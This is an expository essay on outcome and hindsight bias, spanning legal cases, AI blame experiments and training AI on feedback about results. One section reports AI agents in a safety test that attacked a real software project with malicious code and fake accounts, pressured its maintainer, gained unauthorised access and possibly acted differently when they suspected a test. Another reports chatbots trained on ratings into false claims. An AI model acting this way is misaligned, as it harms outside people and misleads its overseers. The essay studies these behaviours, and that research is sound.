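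1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

In four years out of ten, a reviewer would find a written warning of exactly what went wrong. If preventing each hazard costs $100,000 a year, acting on every warning would cost $1 million a year and prevent an average of $500,000 in damage.

Dekker also warns against stopping at human error, which he thinks should be the start of an investigation. Saying that the city should have hired an operator leaves out why the barge broke loose, even though it sounds like a complete explanation of the flood. If the moorings were weak, the next barge to break loose could damage something that no bridge operator can protect. Dekker bases his case mainly on analysing accidents, but it fits the psychologists' finding that people looking back tend to settle on very few causes.

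### The L'Aquila trial

Small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months before a large one killed more than 300 people on 6 April 2009. Six days earlier, experts advising the government on major risks had met in the city. One said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out. In October 2012 a court convicted six experts and a civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

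Many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecution argued that the seven had assessed the risk superficially and falsely reassured residents. Relatives said some of the victims would normally have gone outside after a tremor but stayed indoors that night because of what officials had said. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy.

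The claim that the experts should have seen the earthquake coming is convincing only to someone who knows that it came. Suppose that one in 100 series of tremors like this one comes before a major earthquake. A city that evacuated every time would do so needlessly 99 times out of 100, yet after the one earthquake the tremors would look like a clear warning. The criticism of De Bernardinis, however, would be just as valid if no earthquake had followed, because seismologists had no good grounds for saying that the tremors made a large one less likely.

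Without the earthquake, though, nobody would have prosecuted him. The deaths also affected the evidence, because relatives had to explain the victims' choices long after learning the outcome. The relatives may have been right about the reassurance, but such memories are vulnerable to hindsight bias.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, holding him responsible for the reassurance. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. The trial and appeal judges all knew about the earthquake, so knowing the result can't by itself explain why they disagreed, and the acquittals don't prove that hindsight misled the first court. The two courts also disagreed about what the experts' duties were and who had caused residents to stay indoors.

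### Whether reviews should avoid blame

Aviation investigators and many hospitals try to keep blame out of their reviews. People who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes, and a reviewer who isn't looking for a culprit may find causes they would otherwise miss. This approach also limits the harm from hindsight bias, because a mistaken view of what someone should have foreseen no longer leads to a penalty.

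This approach risks excusing real fault. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, more than half of those that failed were careless. Reviewers who never ask about carelessness would miss this, and they would have little to say about an official who reassures the public without good grounds. Many organisations have therefore adopted a "just culture", which tolerates honest mistakes but not recklessness. Dekker objects that someone still has to decide which is which, usually after learning how badly things turned out.

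In 2009, the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that once a hospital has made it easy for staff to clean their hands, it should penalise doctors who persistently fail to do so. Inspectors can check hand cleaning on an ordinary day, and the hospital can apply the same penalty whether or not a patient caught an infection. This is harder to do for a judgment like the bypass physician's, because there was no simple rule in advance for what he should decide.

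## Judging AI systems after an incident

After an accident involving an AI system, people can blame the machine, the person using it or the company that built it. People do blame machines, whether or not machines can deserve it, and several experiments measure how much. Only some of these experiments vary the outcome, which is necessary to measure an outcome effect. The rest keep the harm the same and vary who or what caused it.

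### Experiments that vary the result

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car has an AI warning system, varying whether the system was active and whether the car crashed. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the system were each responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated an active system 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed (d = 1.64). The driver's rating changed by only 3 points. After a crash, the system's rating was 68 points below the driver's, but when the driver avoided the crash, the two ratings were about equal.

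The system got more credit than blame. Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, but participants may have understood the question differently depending on the ending. A successful warning helps prevent a crash, but a failed warning doesn't cause one, so someone who thought both warnings equally good could still call the system responsible only for the success. The team also ran the crash and escape stories in separate stages with different people, rather than randomly assigning participants to an ending. That could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly one of 86.

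A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI system with a mechanical warning device. In the earlier study, an active AI system scored 47 points higher than an inactive one after a crash. For the mechanical device, the difference was only 14 points and not statistically significant. Every story in the follow-up ended in a crash, so it did not test whether people would also credit a mechanical device for an escape.

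In *The Blame Game*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers after accidents, but not after near misses. The 206 participants read about six emergencies, such as a child running out between parked cars. Each emergency had three endings: a near miss, an accident that damaged property, and an accident that also injured someone. Half of the participants read that a human was driving and half that the car drove itself. Participants assigned more blame when the ending was worse, even though they all saw all three endings for each emergency, which usually shrinks an outcome effect.

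Part of the effect may be reasonable inference rather than bias. In the story about the child, the car swerves and either misses everything or hits a parked car, and a car that hits something may have swerved less skilfully. The two accident endings are a better comparison because they differ only in whether the passenger was hurt.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to react faster than humans, so a machine's crash looks like a worse failure. In one emergency, where passengers cross in front of a stopped bus, people blamed the human drivers more, perhaps because they expect a human to see the bus and slow down in advance. The experiment did not test this explanation.

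The two studies are compatible. The warning system had a human driver whom people could blame for a crash, while the self-driving cars did not. Zhang and colleagues asked about blame and trust but not credit, so people might also give self-driving cars extra credit for a rescue.

### Experiments that vary only the agent

*Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) found that its 2,647 participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when the story left out the details of the accident. Without those details, they may have assumed that the machine had failed. They also put a lot of blame on others, such as the car company, when the vehicle drove itself, but not when a human drove.

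*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) specified how a human and a machine each behaved. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and war in which the two acted independently and either could break a norm. People put more blame on whichever broke it, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) suggests that the double standard persists even when people know what the machine did. In its two experiments, a vehicle can either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. People found the same action less justifiable when an autonomous vehicle took it than when a human driver did. Naming the vehicle "Alina" and describing it as if it had thoughts narrowed the gap but didn't close it. People also gave better ratings to actions that spared more lives, but this isn't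 outcome bias, because the deaths resulted from the choice and not from luck.

People sometimes blame the human too much. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, studied cases in which a machine hands a decision over to a person, as when a semi-autonomous car returns control just before a crash. Participants put most of the fault on the person, even one who had little chance of doing better. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between them. Avery's stories all ended in harm, so they can't show whether participants would have found the driver as careless if nobody had been hurt.

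### A suspended fleet

Regulators judging real fleets of cars usually have both a long record and a recent incident to consider. In September 2023, a report found that self-driving taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, had caused 94% fewer accidents in San Francisco than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere.

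Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, present this as one freak accident overriding a considerable benefit. They are right that the accident barely affected the statistics, but it revealed that the taxi could drive off with someone underneath it, a fault that accident totals could not have ruled out. California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which would be wrong even if its cars had a good driving record.

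A regulator may also have to act when nobody has been hurt. Imagine another company whose driverless cars have covered 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Then several drive into a freeway construction closure. They hit nobody, but the regulator has to decide whether to restrict the cars.

If the comparison with human drivers is fair, the record is strong evidence that the cars were much safer on average, but much weaker evidence about how they handle rare situations. Suppose a car meets a closure like this once every million miles and always handles it wrongly, but only one mistake in 100 injures anyone. Over 270 million miles, the cars would make 270 such mistakes and have about three injury crashes as a result. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, an 82% reduction means the company's cars had 180. Fixing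 the fault would increase the reduction only to 82.3%.

The freeway incident is evidence of such a fault, and the mistake was probably not a fluke, since several cars made it. The incident can't show how often the cars would injure people on freeways, or whether human drivers would injure fewer. Barring the cars from freeways but leaving them on city streets would fit this evidence fairly well.

### A severe verdict without any harm

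The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took part in 43 of the 122 runs, including nine of those 10. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

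The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI (2026) still called the incident serious, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations judged the model by what it had tried to do, although it would have been easy to be lenient after a harmless outcome. The maintainer's alertness is not a reason to think better of the model.

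AISI's decision to leave the internet connection on is harder to judge. AISI says that it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Anyone who knows about the incident will easily believe that AISI was too slow. But such settings were common practice, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. The fairest criticism is that uneventful tests of weaker models were never good evidence that the same settings would be safe for stronger ones, which would be true even if the incident had not happened.

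### Running the decision again

Reviewers can *replay* an AI system's decision by running the system again from the same starting point to see how often it makes the same choice and what follows. A hospital board can't do this with a physician's decision to operate. If the model that deleted a folder without checking for a backup skips the check in 30 of 100 replays, its rate of doing so is about 30%, give or take 9 points. That estimate doesn't depend on whether the backup had failed on the day of the incident.

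In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) did this for the July incident. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from it in a simulation with no internet access. They also edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

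The edits help show how the model's knowledge affected its actions. Reviewers of human decisions can often only guess at this. In the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. But the model continued in every replay the team observed, even with all 16 edits. When the team separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%), though with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

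To find out whether the behaviour was peculiar to one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic's models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's:

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not attacking in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
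| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

The last two models have the same rate but probably different dispositions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack if the task were easier. Counting attempts can therefore hide differences between decisions, just as counting injuries can.

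Simulations like these can be run before any incident occurs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests run before the model's public release, when there was no outcome to bias anyone's judgment.

### What a replay can get wrong

A replay is rarely an exact repeat. In the AISI replays, the model worked from an edited summary, and another program simulated the replies from websites and people. The instruction not to attack appeared in the model's own notes, but in practice it would often come from the user or operator, whose instructions a model might follow more reliably than its own notes.

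A replay that begins just before the act gives a rate only for runs that get that far. If one run in 50 reaches that point and the model then always goes ahead, the replay will show a rate of 100%, but the overall rate is 2%. The 100 simulated challenges have a milder version of this problem. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, so Mythos 5's 60% is its rate when the obvious approaches have already failed.

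A model may also recognise that the situation isn't real. It may then attack more readily because it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better than usual because it suspects a test of its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the team left it out of the replays. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, but newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so their lower attack rates could reflect better conduct or better detection of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, and their data don't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

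A replay also cannot restore anything that nobody recorded. During the July test, one agent left behind accounts and public messages, and later agents found and used them. Replaying a later run without that material would test a different situation. Because later agents used what an earlier one had left, the nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped were not nine independent choices, so nine out of 43 is a less reliable estimate than it looks.

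Finally, the reviewers still know the outcome. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Every invalid argument they found supported the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. People who know the right answer may more easily spot bad arguments for the wrong one, so having people who don't know the outcome review the same responses would be a useful check.

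Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole finding. Human programmers use AI assistants too, so the file was poor evidence whoever the maintainer turned out to be. The team also applied the same list to every model, and Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any of the others.

### Incidents that never reach the record

Replaying a model from one starting point shows how often it makes a particular choice. To learn which kinds of situations are dangerous, reviewers turn to records of past incidents, but those records mostly contain cases that went wrong. Lehner and Yeo illustrate the problem with invented figures for doctors who use AI to look for cancer. Among 4,000 patients, the AI leads doctors to find 100 cancers they would have missed and to miss 40 they would have found. A missed cancer usually prompts a review, so the hospital learns of 32 of the 40 errors. Hardly anyone reviews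 a correct diagnosis, so it learns of only one of the 100 successes. The hospital's records therefore make the AI look harmful, even though it helped far more often than it hurt.

Selective records also make warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose that a company runs an AI agent 1,000 times, and that in some runs the agent tries to open a system outside its task:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
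|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tried to open an outside system | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| Agent did not | 2 | 798 | 800 |
| All runs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The warning sign is useful because harm is 16 times as likely when it appears (4% of runs) as when it doesn't (0.25%). But 96% of the runs that show it end without harm. Suppose the company's database contains only the ten harmful runs. Eight of them show the sign, so every recorded run that shows it ended in harm. A reviewer who relied on the database could easily conclude that the engineer on duty had ignored a sign that harm was almost certain, when the chance of harm was 4%.

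Partial reporting still leaves the risk overstated. If staff report one in ten of the harmless runs with the sign, the database gains about 19 near misses, and harm appears to follow the sign in 8 of 27 runs, or about 30%. That is more than seven times the true figure. A database of harmful runs alone also can't show whether the sign predicts harm. If agents had tried to open outside systems in 80% of the harmless runs too, the sign would have no predictive value, but the ten entries would be the same.

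AI developers can often avoid this problem because they also keep transcripts of uneventful runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them but missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review.

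The wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe. If the search worked, that is good evidence that such cases were rare. It doesn't show how many milder cases there were, and a reviewer would need to count those to work out how often a warning sign leads to nothing worse.

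## Training AI on feedback about consequences

Reviewers judge a single decision after an incident, but developers who train a model on consequences collect thousands of such judgments. Each judgment pushes the model slightly towards the kinds of decisions that were rated well. If knowing the results biases the judgments, the model learns that bias.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hope

Liang and colleagues argue for waiting by using the example of the shopper who gives a high rating to a chatbot that wrongly promised her an 8K television. They measure the value of such a conversation in two ways. Its *foresight value* is how well the shopper expects to do, given what she believes after the conversation. Its *hindsight value* is how well she can expect to do according to a world model, a program that predicts results without taking the chatbot's answer into account.

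They score a purchase as −1 if the product lacks a feature the shopper required, and 0 if she buys nothing. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the best buy scores 1. Suppose the chatbot leaves her 95% sure that the cheapest television has 8K. The foresight value of buying it is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

If the store's records don't give the resolution and the world model puts the chance of 8K at 30%, the hindsight value is

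0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40.

A more confident sales pitch can raise the first figure but not the second, so training on immediate ratings rewards the pitch whether or not it is true.

Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works like this:

1. The chatbot, which can see the product records, answers the shopper's questions about three products.
2. The shopper buys one of them or leaves.
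3. The world model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding that her new television isn't 8K.
4. The shopper compares the whole experience with one at another store and says which was better.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answers that shoppers preferred.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step.

### What the shoppers ended up with

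In most of the experiments, a larger language model played both the shopper and the world model. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' purchases scored −0.71 on average, which was worse than buying nothing. When the team trained the same chatbot on simulated results, its rating was 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18, a modest gain over buying nothing.

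The world model didn't need to be very accurate. When the team used the chatbot's own, much smaller model to simulate the results, the purchases still scored 0.12. The smaller model made more mistakes, but the chatbot couldn't cause or exploit them by changing what it told the shopper.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate feedback raised people's satisfaction at the time but lowered the true value of their choices, while training on simulated results raised that value.

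They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase had the feature they needed:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
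| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer who saw only immediate ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Simulated results can still miss a fault. In one test, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on simulated results recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable model, although another suitable one cost $770. The shopper got adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper machine, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing full information about every product, but real customers rarely get that.

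A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate feedback affects a chatbot's honesty. When the chatbot had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the records showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The team also estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. By that measure, the training reduced the accuracy of the chatbot's beliefs about the products less than it reduced the honesty of its claims.

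### Waiting for real results

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, points out that developers can cheaply collect ratings of single conversations and easily train on them, but rarely measure longer-term results. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried collecting later ratings with a browser extension. It asked eight people to rate conversations with chatbots, then asked again when an email on a similar subject appeared, 44 hours later on average. Among the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant had relied on a chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

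This is weak evidence that later ratings differ systematically. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant change among the five kinds of rating reported. An email doesn't show that anyone had acted on the advice. The study also had no comparison group that rated the conversations again without learning anything new, so some ratings may have drifted anyway.

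Even a reliable fall in ratings would be hard to interpret. Ratings of clarity fell in 29 conversations and rose in none, although the text hadn't changed. One participant didn't realize that a chatbot's recipe was confusing until they cooked from it, so they had learned something about the text. But someone whose dinner disappoints them may also find fault with instructions that were clear.

### When luck picks the winner

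In the shopping tests, a bad purchase usually meant the advice was bad, because whether a television had 8K was settled before anyone bought it. But the bypass patient can die even after excellent advice. In a case like that, a single result is weak evidence about the advice, so training on it partly rewards luck.

Suppose a sound action succeeds 90% of the time and an unsound one succeeds 60% of the time. A rater sees one result of each and prefers whichever succeeded. If the results are independent, the chances are:

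| | Unsound action succeeds | Unsound action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound action succeeds | 54% | 36% |
| Sound action fails | 6% | 4% |

The comparison produces a winner in 42% of pairs (36% + 6%), and the unsound action wins in 14% of those (6/42). A model trained on only one such pair could therefore learn to prefer the unsound action.

Averaging over more results corrects this. If the rater sees ten results of each action, the sound action has more successes about 92% of the time and the unsound one less than 3% of the time. The rest are ties. With a hundred results of each, the unsound action would almost never have more successes.

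Many separate comparisons would also rank the actions correctly here, because the sound action wins six times as often as the unsound one. This works only when the sounder action usually has the better outcome, which isn't always true.

### A rare disaster that comparisons hide

Suppose a safe option always pays 1. A risky option pays 1.2, except that once in 1,000 times it loses 1,000. Its expected value is

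0.999 × 1.2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.1988,

or about a fifth of the value of the safe option. Yet if a rater compares one result of each, the risky option wins 99.9% of the time. More comparisons only make it clearer that the risky option usually wins.

The problem is that a preference label records which result was better but not by how much. The rater gives the risky option one win for a gain of 0.2 and the safe option one win for avoiding a loss of 1,000. Liang and colleagues fit their reward model to such labels with a standard formula,

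P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to A and B. The difference between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A wins. For the sound and unsound actions, the odds are 6:1, and the sound action scores 1.8 points higher. For the risky and safe options, they are 999:1, and the risky option scores 6.9 points higher. The reward model would prefer the worse option here much more strongly than it preferred the better one before.

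A numerical reward includes the size of the loss, so the average eventually shows which option is better, though this may take many tries. After 1,000 tries, there is a 37% chance that the risky option has never lost, in which case its average is still 1.2. After 10,000 tries, the chance that its average is above 1 is only about 1 in 2,000.

RLHS could run into this problem if developers used it for risky decisions. Hindsight value is an average over possible results, but if each training comparison shows the rater only one simulated result per option, the rater will nearly always prefer the risky option, because the disaster will rarely appear. Developers could avoid this by simulating 10,000 results for each option and showing the rater the average, but only if the world model includes the disaster and gets its frequency about right.

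### Noise and bias in rewards

A noisy reward is often wrong in any one case, but if it is unbiased, its errors average out to zero over many cases. The noise therefore slows a model's learning without changing what it eventually learns. Suppose a model advises patients like the one in the bypass case, and its reward is the number of years each patient lives afterwards. Assume for simplicity that every patient who survives the operation lives exactly 15 more years. The reward for recommending surgery is then 15 or 0, never the expected 13.8. Over 1,000 patients, though, the average reward will probably be within about a quarter of a year of 13.8, well above the 10 years expected without surgery.

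Outcome bias does not average out. Suppose people rate an AI's advice as Aiyer and colleagues' participants rated the physician's decision, at 1.81 on average if the patient lives and 0.45 if he dies. Suppose also that they would give 1.81 without knowing the result. With an 8% death rate, their average rating for recommending surgery will be

0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45 = 1.70.

Now suppose they would rate advice against surgery 1.75, and that nothing happens afterwards to change that rating. Before the results are known, they prefer the advice to operate. Afterwards, they rate that advice 1.70 on average, so their ratings favour the advice against surgery. Collecting a million more ratings would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

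The bias lowers the average rating by only 0.11 points here, so it reverses only close decisions. But the penalty grows with the risk, and would reach 0.54 points if 40% of patients died, even if surgery were still clearly their best chance. A model trained on such ratings could learn to avoid risky treatments that the sickest patients need. When two actions differ only in how often they succeed, as in the 90% and 60% example, the bias would still favour the better one.

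Hindsight bias could distort training differently, because raters who think a danger was obvious may mark down advice that didn't mention it. The model may then learn to warn about everything. Such advice would look prudent after any accident, as the Duluth memo did with its long list of hazards, but it would be of little use beforehand.

Removing the human rater doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies that recommend videos and posts moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the service. People who feel addicted to a service also keep using it, so waiting longer to measure this wouldn't reveal the harm. Even if the reward were perfectly accurate, an AI might still reach good results by steps no human would accept, as Farquhar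 and colleagues worry.

### Which decision gets the blame

Results often follow a series of decisions, and someone then has to work out which ones mattered. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 people who played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser suggested how many of the player's five aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other suggested how many should attack the enemy's. The player made the final choice each time and saw a final score when the game ended.

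Players tended to score best when they sent out defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser's usual strategy was to send several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late after a bad game, while they usually kept their timing after a good one (p = 0.002 for the difference). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong decision, and therefore the wrong adviser.

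The players may have been more sensible than this suggests. Holding back the attack leaves more aircraft for defence, so a player who switched may have correctly seen that the defence was the problem but chosen a poor way to fix it. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players linked their losses to weak defence. They collected the players' explanations but did not analyse them, so they had to infer from the moves what players blamed for their losses. They also identified the best strategy from game scores and did not prove that it was best.

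The experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistakes, either. Every player waited until the end for the final result, and none played a version with quicker feedback. Players could also see a running score throughout. The games varied in difficulty too, so some players who changed their strategy after a defeat may have played a hard game well and had little to correct.

Training algorithms face a similar difficulty, called *credit assignment*. Suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps and receives one reward at the end. The simplest method credits every step equally, which punishes harmless steps in failed runs and rewards careless ones in successful runs. Over many runs, most of these errors cancel, because a harmless step appears about as often in successes as in failures. They don't cancel when two steps always occur together. If the agent always writes a log entry just before it deletes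 a folder without checking for a backup, nobody can tell from the rewards alone which step causes the losses, however many runs there are.

*RELACE* (2026) describes a way to assign credit to individual actions. After a run ends, the method recalculates how likely the model would have been to take each action if it had been given the result. In methods of this kind, a large change in probability suggests that the action had something to do with the result. The agent never sees the result while it is acting, so the method uses hindsight only for learning. However, it relies on the model's judgment of how actions and results are connected, which may be wrong. Agents that write lessons for themselves after a run rely on the same kind of judgment.

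Credit is hardest to assign when consequences take months to appear. Denton and colleagues worry that models trained to please users in the moment may weaken users' skills over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. But they acknowledge that such effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviours, because many other things influence people over the same period. A developer could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and compare the groups a year later. With enough users, the other influences would roughly balance out. The comparison would show which version was better for people, but not which of its thousands of answers were responsible.

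## Outcome and hindsight bias in language models

A model trained on biased human ratings can learn the bias. So far, replacing the human raters with a language model hasn't reliably removed outcome bias or hindsight bias. Language models have no reputation to protect and no grief to affect their judgment, but they learned from text by people who often knew how things had turned out. Some early models showed larger hindsight effects than people did, and a chance failure can still make some current models avoid a sound choice.

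### The flood story, with models as judges

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave four models from that year Kneer and Skoczeń's story about the farmer whose workers' lodgings may flood. Each model first read the story without an ending and estimated the risk. It then saw its own estimate and one of the two endings, and answered six questions about the risk, the farmer's reasons, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

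When people answered in this order, the largest effect of the ending was a Cohen's d of 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects on the six questions ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. A fourth model, Gemini Pro, gave only 28 usable answers in 100 attempts, and its answers shifted significantly only on the two questions about probability.

These values partly reflect how little the models' answers varied. Their average standard deviation was 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people, and dividing the same difference by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d. A difference that gives a d of 0.83 among people would give about 1.5 among the models. The smaller spread could therefore explain the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest. All the answers also concern a single story, so running a model 100 times shows how consistently it reacts to that story but gives little information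 about how it would judge others.

People tend to judge the two farmers more consistently when they see both endings together, and most then give them similar ratings for negligence. GPT-4 also gave similar negligence ratings, and its ratings of blame and punishment still depended on the ending, as people's do. However, it put the chance of a flood at exactly 50% for both farmers in all 99 usable runs, which looks more like a default answer than a considered estimate. When Claude 2.1 saw both endings, its negligence ratings depended less on the ending, but its blame ratings depended on it more (d rose from 4.47 to 6.37). For Llama 2, seeing both endings increased the ending's effect on nearly every question.

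### Tests of newer models

All four of those models are now long out of date. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied more recent ones in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*. According to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the models' judgments shifted in the direction of hindsight when they had a patient's complete timeline. As with people, some of that shift may be fair inference rather than bias.

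Some tests can't make this distinction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) treats any shift towards the true value as a sign of hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a finer design with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model estimates how likely an outcome is under four conditions:

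- It doesn't know what happened.
- It knows what happened and has to say what it would have predicted.
- It gets the same question, plus an instruction to set the outcome aside.
- It knows what happened and simply has to say how likely the outcome is.

Suppose a model gives 60%, 75%, 68% and 99%. Knowing the outcome raised its reconstructed prediction by 15 points, and the instruction removed 7 of them. The last answer shows that the model understood what it read. If the last answer had been 80%, a small hindsight shift might only mean that the model had ignored the outcome.

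Jhang mainly tested whether models become less biased when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 tests planned for hindsight and four other biases, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error when gpt-oss-120b had to confirm outcomes it had just read about. Asking for more estimates evidently does not reliably reduce bias.

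### Hindsight in the case file

Hindsight in the records a model reads can affect its answers even if the model itself is unbiased. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examines tests in which language models diagnose real hospital patients. Test builders usually take the case description from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues had four small models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% with a summary written in the usual style of these tests, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores but left the gaps about the same. The remaining text still included strong clues, such as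 "melena", a term for black stools, which often indicate bleeding in the gut.

Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the arrival record didn't include the doctor's first conversation with the patient, who may have mentioned the black stools herself. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on hindsight. But a hospital that gave a model the discharge notes and asked whether a physician should have spotted the diagnosis would be setting the model an easier problem than the physician may have faced.

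### A lesson written after bad luck

Some AI agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If a sound decision fails by chance, the lesson could make the agent less likely to repeat it. Nakayashiki tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, and fixed the analysis plan before collecting the data.

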